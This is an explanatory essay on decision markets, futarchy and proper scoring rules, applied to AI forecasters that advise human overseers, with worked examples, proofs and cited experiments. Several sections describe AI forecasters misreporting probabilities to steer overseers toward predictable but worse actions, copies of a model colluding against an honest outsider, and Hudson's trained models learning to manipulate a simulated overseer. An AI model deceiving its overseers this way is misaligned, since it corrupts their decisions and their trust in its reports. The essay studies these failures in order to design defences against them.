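The random decisions would have to be carried out, which limits where the method can be used. A city that approves thousands of small building permits a year could decide a few of them at random. A national government might take decades to consider 1,000 important bills, and nobody would believe a promise to decide at random whether to go to war. As Hanson says, randomly rejecting proposals is less damaging than randomly adopting them, but randomly rejecting a bailout during a banking crisis could still cause enormous harm.

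### Asking an AI system what approval would lead to

An overseer can run into the same problem without a market. Suppose a company's AI forecaster has learned from records of past decisions, and an overseer asks it how likely a data loss is if she approves an emergency shutdown of the computers. Overseers have mostly ordered shutdowns when they suspected an attack. If the forecaster treats her approval as another such order, it will infer that an attack is probably under way.

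Suppose an attack occurs in 10 percent of cases. An attack destroys data half of the time if the computers stay on and a fifth of the time if the company shuts them down. Without an attack, no data is at risk. Overseers have an alarm that sounds in 90 percent of attacks and 5 percent of other cases. They order a shutdown whenever it sounds. The forecaster doesn't know about the alarm.

| | If the computers stay on | If the company shuts them down |
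|---|---|---|
| Risk of data loss, judging by past decisions | 0.6% | 13.3% |
| Risk of data loss that the choice would cause | 5% | 2% |

A rule that used the first row would never order a shutdown, although shutting down always makes a loss less likely. The forecaster would have answered its question correctly. This is the bailout problem again, and it would also lead a guardrail like the one in Bengio's design, which compares the risk of an action with the risk of abstaining, to block the shutdown as dangerous.

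The bias can also make a dangerous plan look safe, as in the earlier example, where traders considered only the cases in which Plan A passed inspection. Records of past approvals can mislead a forecaster in the same way.

Giving the forecaster everything the overseers know before asking for a forecast is the closest equivalent to letting insiders trade. If the forecaster knows that the alarm has sounded, it can infer a two-thirds chance of an attack. The risk of data loss is then 33 percent with the computers on and 13 percent after a shutdown, so the comparison favours the shutdown. Overseers must therefore record their reasons, including suspicions they might not normally write down. If they learn anything new after the forecast, they should ask for another one before deciding.

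An overseer can also reword the question to ask what would happen if a coin flip ordered the shutdown. A market can't settle bets on a coin flip that never takes place, but a model can still produce an answer. The answer's accuracy depends on how well the model captures the causes involved, and records of past decisions may not be enough to check it. A model that forecasts past cases accurately may not answer this question equally well.

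She could check some answers by letting chance decide cases where either choice is safe. For example, the company could randomly postpone 5 percent of the small, reversible changes it would otherwise approve, and compare the results with the forecasts. It could also run randomized tests on copies of its computers, where a loss would do no harm. It should not randomly approve plans that might destroy the only copy of its records, so forecasts about the most dangerous plans would remain the hardest to check.

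If the overseers follow a fixed rule and use only the forecast, the forecaster learns nothing new from their approval. That removes this bias, but it also gives the forecaster complete control over which plan the company chooses.

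## Can a forecaster be rewarded for honesty when its forecast decides the action?

A reward for accuracy can be enough to make a forecaster misuse that much control, even if it has no goals of its own, because some actions have more predictable results than others.

### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's reward based on the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. The best-known example is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This score is zero if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 1, and negative otherwise.

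Suppose a forecaster believes that a project has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time. If it reports 70 percent, its expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. Reporting 90 percent would lower that to −0.76, and reporting 50 percent to −0.69. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers of large language models train them on the same formula with the sign reversed.

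An honest forecaster still earns more on some questions than on others:

| True chance of the event | Expected score of an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 25% or 75% | −0.56 |
| 5% or 95% | −0.20 |
| 1% or 99% | −0.06 |

These differences are harmless as long as the forecaster can't influence which questions it gets, but they become a problem once its answer can change what happens.

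### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system reports a probability p, the chance of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would be accurate once published.

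None of them maximises the expected logarithmic score. A forecast of 10 percent has an expected score of −0.33. The system does best by forecasting about 97 percent, which frightens enough readers to raise the chance of a run to 94 percent and gives an expected score of −0.25. That forecast would be slightly inaccurate, and it would help cause a bank run that an accurate forecast of 10 percent would probably have avoided.

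Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the probability it brings about. The more strongly the forecast influences the outcome, the larger the error can be, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common in their simulations. For a yes-or-no question, a designer who can limit the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but no scoring rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

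Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose an epidemic is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials order distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of an epidemic above 50 percent. A forecast of 80 percent leads to no epidemic, and a forecast of 30 percent leads to one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses an example like this to argue for conditional forecasts. A forecaster who reports a 100 percent chance of an epidemic without distancing and zero with it is right whatever the officials do.

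Futarchy already uses conditional forecasts. These forecasts solve the problem as long as they affect the outcome only through the action, so the options have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap and be disappointed because of it.

### When the forecast picks the action

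Conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new way to mislead, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010. In their example, an overseer takes whichever of two actions has the better forecast. Action 1 has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25 percent chance.

- If the forecaster is honest, the overseer takes action 1. The expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69.
- If the forecaster reports only 20 percent for action 1 and is honest about action 2, the overseer takes action 2. The expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56.

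The lie halves the chance of a good outcome and raises the forecaster's score. It is hard to detect because the overseer never sees what action 1 would have done. If she checked the forecaster's record over many decisions like this one, she would find good outcomes 25 percent of the time, as forecast.

Othman and Sandholm consider a single forecaster and an overseer who always takes the action with the best forecast. They prove that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't treat some outcomes as more desirable than others, can guarantee both that the overseer takes the best action and that the forecaster is honest about it. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for overseers who may respond to forecasts in any way. With such overseers, an ordinary scoring rule may not even secure an honest forecast for the action taken.

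Hanson's refunds create a similar incentive for the last trader in a decision market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market forecasts is more likely to be profitable. The market forecast is 67 percent for solar and 40 percent for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar has only a 33 percent chance. The market pays her for how much she improves on the previous forecast, as measured by a quadratic score.

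If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and her correction earns her an expected 2/9 of a point. The company then has a 33 percent chance of profit instead of 40. A later trader could profit by correcting the wind forecast, so the lie works only just before trading closes. This trader prefers solar, not for its predictability, but because she earns points by improving the forecast for the option the company chooses, and she has information about solar that the market forecast doesn't reflect.

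### Choosing at random some of the time

One remedy for decision selection bias also works here. The overseer gives every action some chance of being taken and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action she takes. Suppose she takes the action with the better forecast 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time. An honest forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example then expects:

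0.99 × (−0.69 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (−0.56 / 0.01) = −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Reporting 20 percent for action 1 would lower its total to about −1.48. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, the forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities, as long as it trusts that none is zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that the overseer cannot avoid the randomness if she wants a strict incentive for honesty about every action. To learn which action is best, she must commit to sometimes taking a different one. The payments also become erratic. If the 1 percent case came up and action 2 turned out well, an honest forecaster would score 100 × ln 0.25, or about −139. Hudson adds that the overseer has to know the exact probabilities, and that training an AI system this way takes more data as the probabilities get smaller.

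Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the idea on simulated learning programs. The programs held different clues about the contents of two urns and reported in turn. A decision maker then picked an urn. When the decision maker chose partly at random and adjusted the scores, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When it always picked the urn with the better forecast, the programs learned to manipulate the decision maker, although its decisions often remained surprisingly good. Honesty isn't guaranteed under the theorem, but a manipulative forecaster could still give useful advice much of the time.

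### Paying the forecaster by results

The overseer could instead give up symmetry and pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is for the overseer, an approach that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed in 2020. If the forecaster earns 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, its expected payment is 0.5 if she takes action 1 and 0.25 if she takes action 2, so it has an incentive to get her to take action 1.

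This makes the choice right but not the forecast. The forecaster could report a 90 percent chance for action 1 and earn just as much. Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a small proper score. The overseer has to know the smallest possible difference in value between two actions, and must keep the added score below it so that accuracy never becomes worth more than the right choice. Here the difference is 0.25. Suppose she adds 0.2 × (1 − the squared error of the forecast for the action taken):

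| Report | Action taken | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.65 |
| 90% for action 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 20% for action 1 | 2 | 0.41 |

The drawback is that the overseer must put a value on every outcome, which Hudson calls a famously difficult part of AI alignment. Futarchy already meets much of this requirement, because the legislature has to define a welfare measure anyway. But a forecaster rewarded for a high measure would have a reason to game it, which a pure forecaster doesn't have. Hudson also notes that the method can fail if an outcome changes the overseer's values or her ability to report them honestly.

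The method also works better with one adviser than with several. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, say it is an open question how to pay several advisers whose information leads them to give conflicting advice.

### Forecasters who already have a stake

A forecaster may care about the decision for reasons unrelated to its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely, rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so may have a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

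Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40 percent or more, and pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent expects 0.79 for saying so and 0.78 for saying 40 percent. If the rental brings the forecaster a benefit worth more than 0.01, it gains by lying. Boutilier's solution is to subtract the value of that benefit from the payment whenever the mayor rents the hall. The payment and benefit together then equal an ordinary proper score, so the forecaster again does best by reporting what it believes.

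The mayor must know what the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows how to limit both the size of the lie and the damage to her decision when she knows this only roughly. An overseer of an AI system with hidden goals would be much worse off, since she can't compensate for goals she doesn't know. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, just as the choice of venue doesn't affect the rain. His rule therefore doesn't by itself solve Othman and Sandholm's problem.

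### Scoring against a proxy

Another solution is to score forecasts against something the overseer will observe whatever she decides. Suppose a company must choose between two new products. It runs a small trial of one of them and keeps the result secret. The experts forecast how each product would do in such a trial, and the company scores their forecast for the tested product against the result. Since the experts' payment doesn't depend on which product the company launches, the company can simply launch the one they forecast to do better.

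The company has to convert a forecast about the trial into a forecast about the product. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the clue is favourable two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. A 50 percent chance of a favourable clue implies a 50 percent chance that the option is good, while a 42 percent chance implies only about 25 percent. A one-point error in the forecast of the clue becomes a three-point error in the forecast of whether the option is good.

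Simulated programs trained this way did about as well as a calculation that used everybody's information. An overseer without a trial of her own could use one adviser's private information as the proxy, or reward two advisers for agreeing with each other and penalize them for agreeing blindly. But the advisers must not collude with each other or with the forecasters.

This method seems promising for AI oversight because a company can often run a trial migration on a copy of its computers. The company would have to keep the result from the forecaster, and the trial would have to resemble the real migration in the ways that matter.

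### Betting on policies instead of forecasts

An overseer could also do without forecasts and let people put money directly behind policies. She would choose a policy at random, with each policy's probability proportional to the money behind it. The further the result fell short of the best possible one, the more money the chosen policy's backers would lose, and that money would go to the backers of the other policies.

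This stops a trader from condemning a policy and then collecting a refund because nobody tried it. But backing a policy is risky even for someone who knows exactly what each one would do. Suppose policy A would score 70 out of 100 and policy B would score 50. An investor who backs A loses money every time the overseer chooses it, and gains only when she chooses B. The overseer also has to accept that a policy backed by a tenth of the money will be chosen a tenth of the time. She could run forecasting markets alongside the policy market to reduce the role of luck in the payments, but she would still choose by the money behind each policy.

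### Subtracting the predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose a different way of scoring forecasts. A forecast's expected squared error has two parts: the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the event's own unpredictability. Only the second part gives a forecaster a reason to steer towards events that are easy to predict, so Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of it from the error.

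Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of failure at 25 percent for a routine update. The company applies the update 100 times, and it fails 30 times. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed failure rate is (0.30 − 0.25)², or 0.0025. Chance alone would produce a squared gap of about 0.30 × 0.70 / 99, or 0.0021, and subtracting this leaves an estimated squared error of 0.0004. This estimate is right on average, however predictable the update is.

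With this method, the company doesn't have to choose bad actions just for the sake of randomness, and the overseer doesn't have to state its values. However, the company must observe each scored action at least twice under the same forecast, which rules out unique decisions. The forecaster also loses nothing by lying about an action the company doesn't take, though it no longer gains anything.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

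Hudson's joint scoring rules keep the symmetric score and let the overseer always take the best action, but they require at least two forecasters. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Payment to i = s(i) − (sum of the others' scores) / (n − 1)

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the action the overseer took, and n is the number of forecasters. The payments add up to zero. A more predictable action raises everyone's score, so no forecaster gains by steering the overseer towards it.

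The overseer combines the reports with what Hudson calls the optimistic-max rule. For each action, she looks only at the most favourable forecast anyone has given. She then takes the action for which that forecast is best. With forecasters X and Y in Othman and Sandholm's example, the expected payments are:

| Reports | Action taken | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X says 20% for action 1, Y is honest | 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
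| Both say 20% for action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X says 90% for action 2, Y is honest | 2 | −1.19 | +1.19 |

In the third case the overseer takes the wrong action, but the arrangement isn't stable because either forecaster could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest 50 percent for action 1, which the overseer would then take.

Hudson's main proof generalises this. It concerns equilibria, situations in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own reports.

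1. Every forecaster expects a payment of exactly zero. An honest forecaster never does worse than the others on average, whichever action the overseer takes, so each can be sure of at least zero. The payments add up to zero, so none can expect more.
2. Nobody makes an action look better than the best action really is. If somebody did, the overseer would take an oversold action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it without changing her choice, because she would still go by the rosier forecast. It would then expect more than zero, which step 1 rules out.
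3. Nobody makes the best action look worse than it is. If somebody did, another forecaster could report it honestly. The overseer would take it, since nothing else looks better, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero.

The overseer therefore takes the best action, and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, within limits. If X reported 5 percent for action 2, whose true chance is 25 percent, Y could report just over 50 percent. The overseer would then take action 2, and Y would score better than X on average. In this example, a forecaster can report as little as about 8 percent for action 2 before a rival can gain this way.

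An overseer may not want to rely only on the most optimistic forecast. Hudson shows that if there are two forecasters, the overseer can average their forecasts instead. With three or more, averaging works if the forecasters can coordinate to correct a lie, or if the overseer occasionally leaves one of them out at random. The overseer can also search a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing forecasts for the two halves, so a list of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons.

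Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this result only if it is zero-sum. An overseer who asks two AI systems for forecasts and rewards each only for its own accuracy doesn't get the same protection.

### The experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated overseer had randomly generated preferences. Hudson trained models on the logarithmic score and deliberately let the training account for how each forecast affected the overseer's choice.

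Models trained individually became more accurate about the actions the overseer took. Their accuracy across all actions, including those it didn't take, improved at first and then became much worse, and the overseer's results stopped improving at that point. Errors also reinforced each other. Once a model had made an action look bad, a more accurate forecast would have made the overseer more likely to take it, so training discouraged the model from correcting its error.

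Hudson compared these models with two zero-sum versions. One trained a model against an exact copy of itself, and the other used random changes within the model to generate two different forecasts. Both became more accurate by both measures, and the overseer's results kept improving. When Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer, the version with two different forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than the exact-copy version.

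These results support the theory, but the test was easy. Hudson built the steering incentive into the training, so the experiments don't show how often it would arise by accident. The simulated overseer also chose randomly, with better forecasts making an action more likely to be picked, while the main theorem is about an overseer who always takes the action with the best forecast.

### What if the forecasters know different things?

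The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for a scheme meant to gather information, and Hudson says the main theoretical task ahead is to relax it.

Without it, a forecaster can earn more by misreporting. Suppose X and Y both correctly give action 1 a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. X knows that the true chance for action 2 is 45 percent, but Y has old data and reports 10 percent. If X is honest, the overseer takes action 1, and X earns nothing because Y's forecast for it is just as good. If X reports 51 percent for action 2, the overseer takes that instead and X expects to gain 0.40. Like the last trader in the solar market, X profits by moving the decision to the action its rival knows least about. The overseer gives up only five percentage points in the chance of a good outcome here, but joint scoring was supposed to remove this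 incentive.

The optimistic rule can also choose badly when everyone is honest. Suppose one forecaster mistakenly gives solar energy a 67 percent chance and a better-informed one gives it 33 percent, while both give wind 40 percent. The overseer invests in solar. She tends to follow whichever forecaster most overestimates an action's chances, and adding forecasters makes a large overestimate more likely. Averaging the forecasts reduces this problem, but here the average for solar is 50 percent, so she would still choose it.

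Copies of one model come closer to having the same information, but they also share its errors and might coordinate. If two copies always give identical reports, each scores zero however accurate the reports are. Hudson's training method avoids this by treating the opponent's forecast as fixed during each update, so a model still improves its score by becoming more accurate.

Once deployed, two copies with the goal of getting the overseer to take action 2 could both report 20 percent for action 1 without either losing points. One honest outsider would defeat that plan, because the overseer would go by the outsider's forecast of 50 percent. But the outsider couldn't stop the copies from reporting 90 percent for action 2. They would lose points, but might do it anyway if their goal outweighed the score. Joint scoring removes the incentive to steer the decision that comes from the score itself,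 but does much less to counter goals a forecaster already has.

### Predictable actions instead of good ones

For AI oversight, the result about a single forecaster means that a system rewarded only for accuracy may favour actions with predictable results, whether or not those results are good. Sometimes this would make an overseer too cautious. In the earlier example of moving a company's records, Plan A had a 2 percent risk of data loss and Plan B had 0.2 percent. A forecaster scored on predicting data losses would expect a score of −0.10 under Plan A and −0.01 under Plan B. With a penalty of 500 points, the overseer should choose Plan A, but the forecaster would score better by exaggerating Plan A's risk until she chose Plan B.

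In other cases the action with the most predictable outcome is the disastrous one. Suppose a damaged disk holds the only copy of some files. A careful repair has a 50 percent chance of saving them, and a quick repair has a 5 percent chance. The forecaster expects a score of −0.69 if the overseer orders the careful repair and −0.20 if she orders the quick one. If it claimed that the careful repair had only a 4 percent chance, she would choose the quick one, and the files would be lost 95 percent of the time while the forecaster kept an excellent record. The overseer could limit the damage by getting a second opinion whenever all her options look terrible.

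An AI forecaster wouldn't necessarily do this. Training a model on old records gives it no direct reward for steering decisions, since its forecasts can't change those already made. Hudson describes other ways the behaviour could arise. A model might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, or might generalise from predicting the past to influencing the future. Developers could also select for it unintentionally. If a company tested two versions of a forecaster on decisions like Othman and Sandholm's and kept the one with the better record, it would keep the one that scored −0.56 by lying over the honest one that scored −0.69. Bengio's Scientist AI design has a rule against choosing between models by how well their predictions turn out after deployment, and this is a strong argument for that rule.

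According to Boeken and colleagues, a developer can fit a model to the result of each action in the usual way even if the model's earlier forecasts influenced those results, provided they did so only through the actions people took. With enough data and a model capable of representing the truth, its forecasts for those actions will be correct and will stay correct after retraining. But this applies only to actions that people keep taking. If an early version wrongly convinced overseers that careful repairs never work, they would stop ordering them, and no later data would correct the mistake.

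## Can interested parties buy or distort the forecasts?

A forecaster may also lie because it wants a particular decision, even if it loses by lying. Futarchy uses market prices to decide which laws pass, so anyone who would gain from a law has a reason to trade in its market. A builder who would earn $50 million from a new stadium could afford to lose $5 million on bets that got it approved. The contractor who exploited randomised settlement in an earlier example had the same motive.

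### Why pushing a price invites correction

Hanson argues that such traders mostly end up paying other people to correct them:

1. An interested party with no special knowledge buys heavily, and the price rises above the best available estimate.
2. Anybody who sells at that price now expects a profit.
3. Speculators who understand why the party is buying sell until the price is back where it was.
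4. The party has lost money to the speculators, and the decision is the same as before.

Manipulators may even make the forecast more accurate, because other traders can profit by betting against them. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that other traders can only guess. Those traders adjust for the target they expect, so the manipulation doesn't shift the price on average. When they are less certain about the target, they can profit more from finding out the truth, so more of them do, and the price can become more accurate.

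In Hanson's example, traders know that the average proposed city stadium would make a $5 million profit, but only the insiders behind each one know its real prospects. The insiders want their stadium built even if it would lose money. If they all bid up their own stadiums equally, speculators can profit by selling until every price again reflects a $5 million profit. If insiders with better stadiums bid more, speculators will let those prices stay higher, and the bidding reveals what the insiders know. Hanson concludes that insiders can influence the decision only by revealing their information or hiding it.

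Backers can still distort the forecast just by hiding what they know. If stadiums make an average profit of $5 million and traders can't tell good ones from bad, the market would approve every stadium, including one whose backers know it will lose $20 million. The argument that speculators will correct a price distorted by a buyer also assumes that they have plenty of money, can trade cheaply and, hardest to meet, are fairly sure the buyer knows nothing they don't.

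Hanson doesn't think a market with power over an important policy could stay small enough to be easy to manipulate. If both sides had similar amounts of money, their trades would make the market bigger. If one side had much more, speculators who knew this would bet against that side.

### Do the rich get more influence?

Hanson accepts that the rich have more influence over most things, and says a society that dislikes this can tax them more. They can bet more in a betting market, but he expects them to lose money if they do so without correspondingly better information. Writing in 2000, he noted that even Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, had little money compared with all other speculators together. If Gates moved a price and the others were confident he was wrong, they would push it straight back.

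But Hanson thinks other traders would more likely let Gates move the price somewhat, because they would suspect he knew something. That would be sensible, but it would give a rich person with a good record some influence even when he was wrong or lying.

Wealth can also distort a price when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In simple models, the price is roughly an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they have to bet. Suppose landlords with 90 percent of the money expect a housing law to bring the welfare index to 60, while tenants with the other 10 percent expect 40. The price would be about 58. If the tenants are right, the landlords will lose money, but perhaps not for many years, and most of their wealth doesn't depend on these bets. The price would be accurate only if a well-funded outsider asked the tenants and bet on what they said.

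### What it costs to move a price

When an automated market maker uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, raising the price of an asset with a $1 payout from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter, and a larger b makes the price more expensive to move.

If b is $1,000, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about $916. The buyer receives 1,386 assets. If the original price of 0.5 was right, they are worth $693 on average, so her expected loss is $223. Whoever pushes the price back to 0.5 has an expected gain of the same amount. If other traders correct the price ten times and she returns it to 0.8 each time, she will have pushed it up eleven times, for an expected loss of about $2,450.

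Smaller pushes are much cheaper:

| Price moved from 0.5 to | Money needed | Expected loss if 0.5 was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $105 | $5 |
| 0.6 | $223 | $20 |
| 0.8 | $916 | $223 |
| 0.95 | $2,303 | $830 |

Small price distortions matter in futarchy because a gap of a few cents can decide whether a bill passes. The cost of pushing the price rises in proportion to b, the market maker's liquidity parameter, and so does the most the sponsor can lose, which is $693 when b is $1,000. If a government accepted a possible loss of $693,000 on each market, a five-cent push would still cost a manipulator only about $5,000 on average. The market maker alone therefore gives little protection against somebody with $50 million at stake, and the main protection comes from other traders who push the price back.

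### Refunds make some manipulation free

A decision market refunds bets on options that aren't chosen, whereas bets in an ordinary prediction market always stand. A manipulator can therefore bet down the forecast for the option she wants rejected, and she risks losing money only if it is chosen anyway.

Suppose a city will build a stadium at site A or site B, whichever the markets give the better chance of making a profit. The prices are 60 cents for A and 50 cents for B, and both are right. A woman who owns the land at site B has two ways to change the decision, again with a b of $1,000:

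- She can raise B's price to 65 cents. This takes $357, and if the city chooses B, her bets stand and she loses $47 on average.
- She can lower A's price to 45 cents by betting against it. This takes $288, and if the city chooses B, the exchange returns all of it.

With the second method, she loses money only if other traders restore A's price and the city chooses A. Her expected loss is then $45. If she succeeds, she loses only the use of $288 while she waits. The last trader in the earlier solar and wind example used the same method to improve her score.

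Other traders can still stop her. One who raised A's price from 45 cents back to 60 would expect to gain $45, because the city would then choose A and the bets would stand. But a trader who could afford to raise it only to 48 cents would just get a refund. The trick therefore works best just before trading closes, when nobody has time to respond. Averaging prices over a longer period makes the trick harder, but it also increases decision selection bias.

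### What happened when people tried to manipulate markets

The early laboratory results supported Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes two of these studies. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's 2006 experiment, an asset could pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it wouldn't pay, and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out its value. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew these traders would try to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

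In a later experiment by Oprea and colleagues, observers watched a market and predicted whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. Some traders earned a bonus for each observer who predicted a target value unrelated to the truth. These traders tried to move the price but didn't make the observers less accurate.

Deck and colleagues gave manipulators a much better chance. Eight traders each received a clue about which of two events had occurred, and each clue was right two thirds of the time. If six of the eight clues pointed to the same event, for example, its probability was 94 percent. Other participants, called forecasters, watched the trading and divided 100 units of money between the two events, much as an official might divide a budget.

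In one session, a manipulator joined 16 of the 20 trading periods. Each manipulator had four times as much cash as an ordinary trader, or a third of all the money in the market. The manipulators also knew which event had occurred. The researchers paid them only for how much the forecasters invested in the wrong event, so trading losses didn't reduce their pay.

With manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price implied by all the clues was 0.02, compared with 0.69 in one session without them and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and inexperienced ones tended to invest in the wrong event, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

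The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of the periods when they were active. This undermines the idea that manipulation has to be expensive, though some of the profit may have come from knowing the true outcome. They took part in 57 percent of trades but made only 22 percent of the offers to buy or sell. The standing offers overall remained informative, and the most successful forecasters followed them instead of the prices. Futarchy's rule uses only prices, however, and if officials also watched the offers, a manipulator who knew this could distort those too.

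Evidence from real markets is also mixed. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf combined a field experiment with a century of records from political betting markets. Deck and colleagues report that Rhode and Strumpf found almost every attack moved the price at first, but other traders quickly reversed most of the change.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet mainly with play money, and recorded the prices every hour. The bets' effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi also registered a plan to repeat the test in markets with real money.

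These conclusions differ mainly because other traders had better opportunities to counter manipulation in some markets than in others. In the 2006 experiment, the other traders knew which way the manipulators would push the price, and the manipulators also lost money on bad trades. Deck's traders didn't know whether a manipulator was present or which way one would push, and they faced an opponent with a third of the money. Election markets attract many people who follow the news closely, while an obscure question on Manifold may have few traders who would notice a strange price.

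None of these studies tested a decision market that controlled a real policy. A market on a typical bill would probably be more like one on an obscure question than one on a presidential election, but people would have much more to gain from manipulating it than from manipulating other obscure markets. Even a presidential market can be easy to move when it is new. *Price as Focal Point* cites research on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, where the effect of a given trade size on the price fell more than tenfold as the election approached. A market on a bill that is open for only a few weeks might never become that hard to move.

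Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that suspicion of manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. When manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in prices. A binding rule would keep officials from dismissing good prices out of suspicion, but it would also force them to act on manipulated ones.

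### The case for a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to exploit futarchy in an online organisation that issues its own tokens. In the post's examples, a token is normally worth $1, and the organisation adopts a proposal if the token's price is at least 2 percent higher in the market for adoption than in the market for rejection.

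In one attack, a man asks the organisation to pay his consulting company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed. He keeps the adoption price at $1.02 by buying every token that others offer, overpaying by 4 cents on each. He would break even if other traders sold him 25 million tokens. If they sell only 10 million, he loses $400,000 on the tokens and gains $1 million. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels his purchases.

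Many token holders who disliked the proposal might still not sell, because they would rather keep a slightly damaged investment than have none. Allowing outsiders to bet against the proposal would bring in more sellers, though these outsiders would risk losing money if the proposal was better than it looked.

Another attack challenges a central part of Hanson's argument. A proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement worth only $150,000 and keeps the terms secret until approval. A sceptic could sell a million tokens at $1.02, which would earn her $26,000 if the secret terms were bad and lose her $60,000 if they were good. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are good, she expects to lose 0.4 × 60,000 − 0.6 × 26,000 = $8,400, so she doesn't sell, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

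Hanson expected traders to be wary of unclear proposals if most such proposals were insincere. The post points out that honest proposers also have a reason to be vague, since they can buy at a low price and reveal the good news later. If enough of them do this, traders can't treat vagueness as a sign of a bad proposal.

The other attacks rely less on deceiving traders about value:

- A proposer asks for $300,000 for work that would cost him $180,000. If he can keep the price high enough at a cost of $120,000, he does that and skips the work. He does the work only if opposition makes manipulation more expensive.
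- A company asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to harm the organisation if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the rejection price to 96.5 cents, so the proposal passes with an adoption price of 99 cents. Both prices are accurate, but the rule has rewarded extortion.
- A proposer leaves a valuable detail unsettled while people trade, which exploits decision selection bias.

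One commenter replied that traders would punish such proposals more than the post assumes. If an organisation approved one overpriced contract, he would expect more to follow and would value its token 5 to 10 percent lower, rather than 1 or 2 percent. This might deter some extortion, but as the post's author answered, many holders value their tokens well above the market price and might still not sell.

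The post recommends enforceable contracts, markets that let outsiders bet against a proposal, and random decisions. It also recommends that human reviewers reject vague proposals and threats before trading begins, and identifies no other defence that could deal with all five attacks. However, the reviewers could admit harmful proposals of their own and block everyone else's proposals.

This is a serious problem for an organisation that wanted a rule to run by itself. A reviewer deciding whether a proposal's terms are abusive needs some of the knowledge that the market was supposed to supply. The organisation could ban reviewers from trading or making proposals, but that would be hard to enforce online, where people often use false names.

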